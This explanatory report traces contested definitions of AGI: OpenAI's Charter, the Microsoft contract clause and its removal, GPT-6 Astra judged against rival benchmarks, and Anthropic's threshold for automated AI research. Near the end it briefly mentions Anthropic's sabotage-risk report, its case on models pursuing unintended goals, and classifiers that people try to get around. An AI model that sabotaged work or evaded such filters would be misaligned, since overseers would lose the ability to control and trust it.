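OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory, published a statement of principles called its Charter in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on what work a system can do, not on whether it thinks or learns as a person does.

Like "human-level", the wording leaves open which people a system must outperform and whether physical work counts. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of what employers pay for. Machines lower the price of the work they do, so the list of economically valuable work may change as AI improves, unless the contract fixes it as of a certain date. "Highly autonomous" is also vague, because systems can need more or less human direction.

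Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the licences would pay for the work on AGI. The nonprofit would keep AGI itself and could decide not to sell it if that seemed best for humanity.

The announcement also described AGI differently from the Charter, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system that did most office jobs slightly better than the staff might meet the Charter's definition but not this one. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the contract, which had become an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used the Charter's definition almost word for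 word. OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when the company had reached AGI.

### The $100 billion profit test

In December 2024 the news site The Information revealed that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a test based on profit. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (The Information, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

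Microsoft's share probably made up most of that sum. California Insider's coverage of the Musk trial describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. The target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four such increases would take it past $190 billion. If the profit test was tied to the returns investors were entitled to, the AGI threshold would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

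Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A narrow system that designed drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system that outperformed people at most jobs might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The profit test makes more sense as a way to end an investment, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay its investors in full.

The test was also less exact than the dollar figure suggests, because OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of generating the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so any declaration before then would have relied on a forecast that Microsoft could dispute.

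Accounts differ on how the profit test related to the Charter's definition. The Decoder describes the test as an additional requirement, while Futurism, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, describes it as a separate way for OpenAI to declare "sufficient AGI". On that account, the board might still have been able to declare AGI under the Charter's definition long before OpenAI made any money.

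### The 2025 dispute

Reaching AGI would free OpenAI from some of its obligations to Microsoft, so OpenAI had reason to want a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft had reason to want a demanding one. By the end of 2024 the two companies were already renegotiating Microsoft's stake, its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its 20% share of revenue, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. OpenAI wanted to convert its business into a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's support.

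In 2025 the Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so this would have stretched the phrase "most economically valuable work". OpenAI could have argued that a system able to write any software could soon automate most other jobs, but that argument would have relied on a prediction rather than on what the system could already do.

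Microsoft could have sued, but the case might have taken years, so the company preferred to remove the clause. According to the Journal's sources, some Microsoft executives had always considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but in 2019 the company was too far behind in AI to refuse it.

OpenAI's threat was useful even without a winning legal argument, because the vague definition created enough doubt about the outcome to make Microsoft prefer a settlement. If the contract had required a system to outperform people at ninety of a hundred listed jobs, a coding agent would have given OpenAI little bargaining power.

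The Decoder reports that in February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached an AGI milestone, and that in August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term."

### The expert panel and the terms that depended on it

The companies settled in October 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake of about 27% in the new company. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. The table shows the main terms OpenAI announced then (OpenAI, 2025) and six months later (OpenAI, 2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

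| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Hosting of OpenAI's API | Only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
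| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI just to escape its obligations. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not announce who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. The National Academies wolf panel also had to choose between rival definitions, but it published its reasoning. Without agreed criteria, OpenAI and Microsoft would probably have argued about AGI indirectly, through disputes over which experts to appoint.

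The October terms also made AGI matter less. Microsoft would keep its licence even for models built after AGI, and its access to research methods would end by 2030 in any case. AGI still mattered most for the revenue share, because the companies had announced no end to the payments other than the panel's verdict. Microsoft could now build AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits based on computing power, which the companies could measure.

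The nonprofit lost its special claim to AGI, which was no longer outside the commercial deal. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, called this "a poignant loss" in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit could still appoint the new company's directors and block a model on safety grounds.

### Why the companies dropped the clause

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended the contract again, so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison took this phrase to mean that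 the clause was dead, as did Field (2026) in The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

One explanation is that the definition was too vague for a contract worth so much. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to take on the risk of rare disasters. Some early bonds had opaque terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one bond covered. Later bonds use triggers that are easier to observe. The April amendment similarly replaced AGI with a date and a sum of money, and the companies said it gave them "greater predictability".

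A vague clause can still be applied. A panel or a court could have ruled on AGI, just as judges rule on whether someone drove with reasonable care, and some systems would have been clear cases. The definition was no vaguer in April than in February, when the companies reaffirmed it. Its vagueness may have become more pressing as models improved and a declaration became more plausible, but two months of progress seems a weak explanation for the change.

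The commercial relationship had changed more. OpenAI had made cloud deals with Google and Amazon, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion. The analyst Mary Jo Foley writes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but never sued. Foley's colleagues suggested that Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI, and that a looser arrangement might ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft. By June, Microsoft had its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

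Both companies gained from the amendment in ways unrelated to AGI. OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, could count on OpenAI's payments through 2030 unless they reached the cap first, and remained a major shareholder in OpenAI.

The commercial explanation therefore accounts better for the timing, but it does not fully explain why the new deal had no AGI clause. The companies could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and still let the payments stop at AGI. The clause's vagueness is probably part of the reason. It had given OpenAI leverage when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, but after that it mainly left both companies unsure how long the payments would last. Setting an end date removed that uncertainty without requiring them to agree on what AGI was. By September 2026,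 when GPT-6 Astra prompted talk of an "AGI era", OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI. OpenAI worried that companies would race to build AGI without taking enough time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as one way the company's structure gave it good incentives.

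The trigger is less precise than its probability and deadline make it look. The probability is a forecast, and forecasters often disagree widely about AGI even when they share a definition. The trigger is also only an example, which OpenAI could replace with another. In addition, the promise applies only if the rival is ahead of OpenAI. In a close race, evidence that a rival was two years from AGI would often suggest that OpenAI was about as close, and OpenAI could then say that the promise did not apply.

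OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious and shared its values. The Charter does not give this decision to anyone outside the company. The nonprofit's board could in principle take a more detached view than the business, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

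Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain from a definition of AGI that was easy to meet, because its own models might end Microsoft's rights, but under its Charter it has reason to prefer a demanding definition, because a rival's progress might oblige it to stop competing. The Charter's definition is loose enough to support either reading.

The promise gained some official backing in the 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that the company would use those principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but noted that the promise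 is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. It thought the promise would need to be there to be legally binding.

On 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment, OpenAI published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), none of which includes the promise. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the promise, and it left the Charter on its website with the wording intact, so Euronews (2026) went beyond the evidence in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

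Still, OpenAI seems to have moved away from it. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he did not explain in the April document how the new ones related to the Charter. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still held to the promise and to describe how it would carry it out.

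An attorney general would find the promise difficult to enforce. California's agreement lets a San Francisco court resolve disputes, but its explicit requirement is that the company publish the Charter. Delaware's commitment is stronger because it covers using the principles. Even there, a court would have to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety, and what kind of help OpenAI owed it.

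## GPT-6 Astra judged by rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after it dropped the AGI clause from its contract with Microsoft. The model operates browsers, spreadsheets and design software much as a person does, and OpenAI's president said it might mark the arrival of AGI. Researchers had already published several definitions of AGI. Astra meets some of them but not others, and for some the answer is not yet known because nobody has run the required tests.

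### What OpenAI said at the launch

OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack article that Siegler (2026) quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said OpenAI had once expected everyone to agree on when AGI had arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

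OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, one of OpenAI's main partners, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the claim to the Charter's definition, which concerns economically valuable work.

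Two Australian specialists told Information Age that they doubted the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, a prediction that more testing could disprove. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against, so more testing would not resolve her objection.

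Brockman's remark had no formal consequences. OpenAI also announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. That classification did affect the release, and OpenAI did not need a definition of AGI to act on it. According to Fried, the company had slowed the launch to add safety testing and limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

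### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one of the best-known scales in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rated a system's performance separately from its generality, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. General systems have five levels:

- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
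- **Expert:** at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the top 1%.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

A system has to perform at a given level on most mental tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging, and thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

Astra has no official level. *Levels of AGI* did not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system would have to master. Some of Astra's results are far above those of the median skilled adult. OpenAI reported, for example, that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It would be surprising if a fair test still placed Astra at the lowest level, but mathematics is only one of many fields such a test would have to cover.

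An assessor also has to decide which system to assess. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warned that when abilities are spread across several of a company's systems, the one it sells may not have them all.

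Some researchers think that generality alone is enough for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". On this view, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Astra easily qualifies, but so do models several years older. A rule with this threshold would have taken effect before the abilities that worry most lawmakers existed.

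### Scoring ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. The paper derives these from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability contributes up to ten points, so a system that matches the adult in all ten scores 100.

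GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but nothing in the psychology implies that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning.

Astra appears to have no published score on this scale. It would probably beat GPT-5, but its memory score would depend on what counts as memory, which is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of hiding a missing ability, such as giving a model a huge amount of text to consult because it cannot form lasting memories. When Stratechery asked whether AGI would have to learn continuously, Brockman replied that whether a system stored memories in its network or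 in written notes was a detail, and that what mattered was whether it could learn from people and adapt to their needs. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore rate a model's memory as poor even if its written notes met Brockman's standard.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published another framework based on mental abilities. It also has ten abilities, but a different set: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, then report where the system falls within the human range on each ability, producing a profile instead of a single score. Several of the abilities, including attention and metacognition, still lacked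 good tests, and Google DeepMind held a competition to develop some. Astra seems to have no published profile.

### Why the scoring rule can decide the verdict

Two assessors can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Suppose two systems take a test of ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means matching a well-educated adult. These scores are invented:

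| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight abilities, including reasoning | 100 each | 84 each |
| Visual processing | 90 | 84 |
| Storing long-term memories | 10 | 84 |
| Average of all ten | 90 | 84 |

If AGI requires an average of at least 85, only system A passes. If it requires at least 80 in every ability, only system B passes, because system A can hardly form new memories. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed an intermediate rule for a test of ten very different tasks, treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality. With ten abilities and a pass mark of 80, both systems would pass under that rule.

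An average can also be high when a system has one extraordinary ability and lacks all the others. If scores could go above 100, a calculator that scored 900 for mathematics and zero for the other nine abilities would average 90. Hendrycks and colleagues prevent this by capping each ability's contribution to the total at ten points. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be seriously impaired.

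Which rule is better depends on what it is used for. An employer who wanted a system to run a project for a year would have good reason to reject system A. A regulator worried about help with biological weapons would have to take system A seriously, since it has all the knowledge and reasoning of an educated adult and a user could supply the memory it lacks. Walsh's eight-year-old test is close to the strictest rule, because under it a single trivial failure would disqualify Astra.

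### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns and gives no credit for how much it already knows. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to learn "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

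ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This standard is somewhat higher than the ordinary participant's performance because it excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

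Astra was less efficient with money. Its best run cost nearly $19,000, while participants received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The definition does not specify whether "as efficiently" refers to actions, money or energy, and Astra is clearly more efficient than people only in actions.

Astra's score depended heavily on the test setup, meaning the software that connects the model to the games. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort:

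| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapted setup with no reasoning effort than in the standard setup with maximum effort. Saying that Astra "scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore ambiguous without naming the setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% in that setup, which is still a very large improvement.

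In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do because it discarded the model's reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

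The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person playing a game does not forget their train of thought after every move. But ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. Failure on the games is stronger evidence against AGI than success is for it, because a system that cannot learn them lacks a skill that people have, while one that masters them may still lack many others.

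Scores have continued to rise. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 and 95.8% on the older ARC-AGI-2. The perfect score probably came from the adapted setup, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup. By then Google and Anthropic also had models listed above 97%, so these scores no longer distinguish much between the leading systems.

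Like Chollet, Joscha Bach treats learning as essential. Bach, one of the researchers who took up the idea of AGI before companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because it measures only what a model does during the games, not how much data went into training it. A definition that took training data into account when judging how efficiently a system learns would be much harder for Astra to meet.

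### Outperforming people at paid work

The Charter's economic definition has the most obvious practical importance, but no test measures it directly, and the nearest evidence comes from benchmarks of practical tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two other tests of AI agents.

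None of these figures measures the share of economically valuable work that Astra does better than people. A score of 72.6% could be better or worse than an experienced office worker's, and the tasks may not resemble most jobs. Evidence that employers were replacing people with Astra would be more relevant. But many firms take years to change how they work, and in some occupations the law requires a human to sign off, so a system could outperform people at most work well before employment figures showed it.

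The definition also leaves open what it means to outperform someone. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that he could do everything Astra did, but that Astra was faster. Employers often pay for speed, so this could count in Astra's favour under the economic definition. Goertzel also thought that Astra lacked a creative spark, which would matter more to someone asking whether it was intelligent.

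Johnson objected to the whole approach. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition puts little weight on care or ethical judgement. These are good reasons not to use the definition as a theory of intelligence, but weaker objections to using it in a rule about unemployment, where lawmakers want to protect paid work.

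### The argument that AGI was already here

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI was already generally intelligent. They began with a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought that people could recognise clear cases without one, such as that a human being is generally intelligent and a pocket calculator is not. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues argued that we should judge machines the same way.

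Much of the commentary dealt with abilities that critics consider essential. Chen and colleagues answered that a system need not set its own goals, since an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. They said it does not need a body either, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also rejected slow learning as an objection, because a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. This last argument contradicts Chollet, who considers the faster learner more intelligent, and someone who accepts it has little reason to care about ARC-AGI-3.

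Tim Maudlin, one of several philosophers who responded in the comments at Daily Nous, raised an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. An enormous table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message would pass any typed test but would not be intelligent. He thought it reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's behaviour but not from a computer's, because we know other people's brains work much like our own.

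This is a serious objection to the claim that language models are intelligent, but it matters less for most capability thresholds. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the danger would be the same whether the model understood biology or looked up every answer. Drafters concerned with the effects of AI can leave Maudlin's question open, but they would probably need to answer it before giving AI systems rights or responsibilities.

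Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the commentary by Chen and colleagues. They defined AGI by what humans can do, but when critics pointed to tasks that involve controlling a body, they accused the critics of bias towards humans. The obvious fix is to exclude physical tasks from the definition. That would be legitimate, but it would also be a choice about where to put the threshold, which is close to what Marcus meant when he said that Chen and colleagues had redefined the term.

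Will Conner argued that the article dealt too quickly with agency. If general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, an oracle that waits for questions does not have it. Martin Peterson found the article convincing and pointed out that it was a comment rather than a peer-reviewed paper.

Astra strengthens the commentary's case, because it can do more of the tasks people do and needs less supervision. But none of these objections was about how well the models of early 2026 performed, so a better model does not resolve them.

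### A proposal for judging AGI claims

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed DAF-AGI, a procedure for handling such disputes. It is meant for an organisation, such as a government, that has to decide whether somebody else's definition is fit to serve as a public standard, and it does not produce a new definition.

In the first part of the procedure, the user scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute, including how well it brings out hidden assumptions, such as which humans a system has to match. In the second, the user audits the definition's authority by asking who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

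Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, with these results:

| Type of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Could certify it |
| Levels of capability | Did not certify it |
| Profile of mental abilities | Did not certify it |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Did not certify it |
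| Economic | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Rejection of the term AGI | Declined to give a yes or no |

The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, when the best competition entry had solved 24% of ARC Prize's private problems. Anyone repeating the exercise for Astra would have to reconsider the fourth verdict, though ARC Prize's definition still requires the ability to learn any human skill, which nobody has demonstrated.

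The scores are so far one researcher's judgement, because the same person chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration. The paper acknowledges that other people need to apply the procedure independently to see whether they reach similar scores. The audit is useful even without the scores, because most of its questions have factual answers. An audit of the claim made at Astra's launch would record that OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition, sells the model, and has had no outside body to certify AGI since the plan for an expert panel ended.

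Aguilera Briones does not treat an organisation's stake in the verdict as proof that its definition is wrong. The paper compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it, which deserves suspicion even if its technical content is sound. A government that completed both parts of the procedure would know more about each definition and who benefits from it, but it would still have to choose one or write its rule without the term "AGI".

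## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's president welcomed journalists to "the AGI era", Anthropic determined that it had met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. The threshold concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, and does not rely on a definition of general intelligence. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, progress could keep accelerating, leaving people less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour before a more capable model arrives.

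Anthropic rewrote the threshold several times before declaring it met. The threshold was first defined by the work a single model could do, and later by a doubling of the pace of progress. Using a number made the threshold less vague, but whether it had been met now depended on what Anthropic measured and which earlier period it used for comparison.

### The two levels of March 2025

The first version of the policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to define them once it better understood what models at those levels could do.

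The early tests assessed how well a model could work on its own, using tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning before a growing model reached a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

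In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It would reach the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means improving models both by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power.

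Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced them. The higher level required safeguards beyond ASL-3, but Anthropic had mostly not defined those safeguards. A model could therefore have crossed that level before the company knew exactly what it had promised to do.

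On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, AI R&D-4, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Judging whether a model can replace a junior researcher involves deciding which parts of the job count and how much supervision is compatible with "fully" automating it.

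Besides making that judgement, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report seems to have served much the same purpose as the affirmative case, so the exact verdict on the threshold mattered less.

### Precautionary activation for biological weapons

Anthropic had faced similar doubts about biological weapons a year earlier, and in May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution. OpenAI has also classified models on a precautionary basis.

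Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" between models that testers can show give little dangerous help and models that they can show give a lot. Under precautionary activation, the company applies the safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, so the lower edge of the zone becomes the working threshold. That edge is also somewhat vague, because someone has to decide how much confidence is enough, but the company no longer needs to wait for a long laboratory trial before applying them.

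Many of the safeguards Anthropic planned were filters. Smaller AI models called classifiers would check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous exchanges as they happened. Other models would search past conversations for signs of misuse, and staff would fix the filters when people found new ways around them. To prevent theft of the main model, Anthropic planned measures such as requiring more than one person to approve access to it.

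Anthropic narrowed the security standard in these safeguards the same month it activated them. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the safeguards had to stop. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and no company can easily stop a skilled spy on its own staff. Still, a company that writes its own framework can change what a threshold requires as well as when it takes effect.

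Anthropic later judged that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. But a company that applies safeguards without knowing how dangerous its model is depends heavily on those safeguards working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and raised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk.

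The same approach of adding safeguards, such as filters, when in doubt would have been harder to use at higher levels, because a company cannot activate a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND had concluded that such security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

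### Version 3.0 and the meaning of a doubling

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 partly for this reason. It also cited its uncertainty about biological risk and a political climate opposed to regulation. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Version 3.0 instead separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are public goals "rather than being hard commitments". It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

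These changes made it less burdensome for Anthropic to admit that it had crossed a threshold, so the company was less tempted to deny it. But outsiders could also be less sure that a crossing would lead to stronger protection.

The threshold for AI research in version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean either doubling the rate at which models' abilities improve or doubling the productivity of the researchers who improve them. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, specified the first meaning. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

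But the difference between the two meanings is large. Ajeya Cotra uses a simple model to explain why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity.

Suppose a company's models improve by 6 points a year on some scale, 3 from extra computing power and 3 from better methods. To improve by 12 points a year without adding computing power any faster, the company must get 9 points from better methods, three times as many as before. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times as fast allowing for uncertainty.

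Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power for experiments. In the model, if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. After allowing for this, Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double overall progress, but calls this figure very uncertain.

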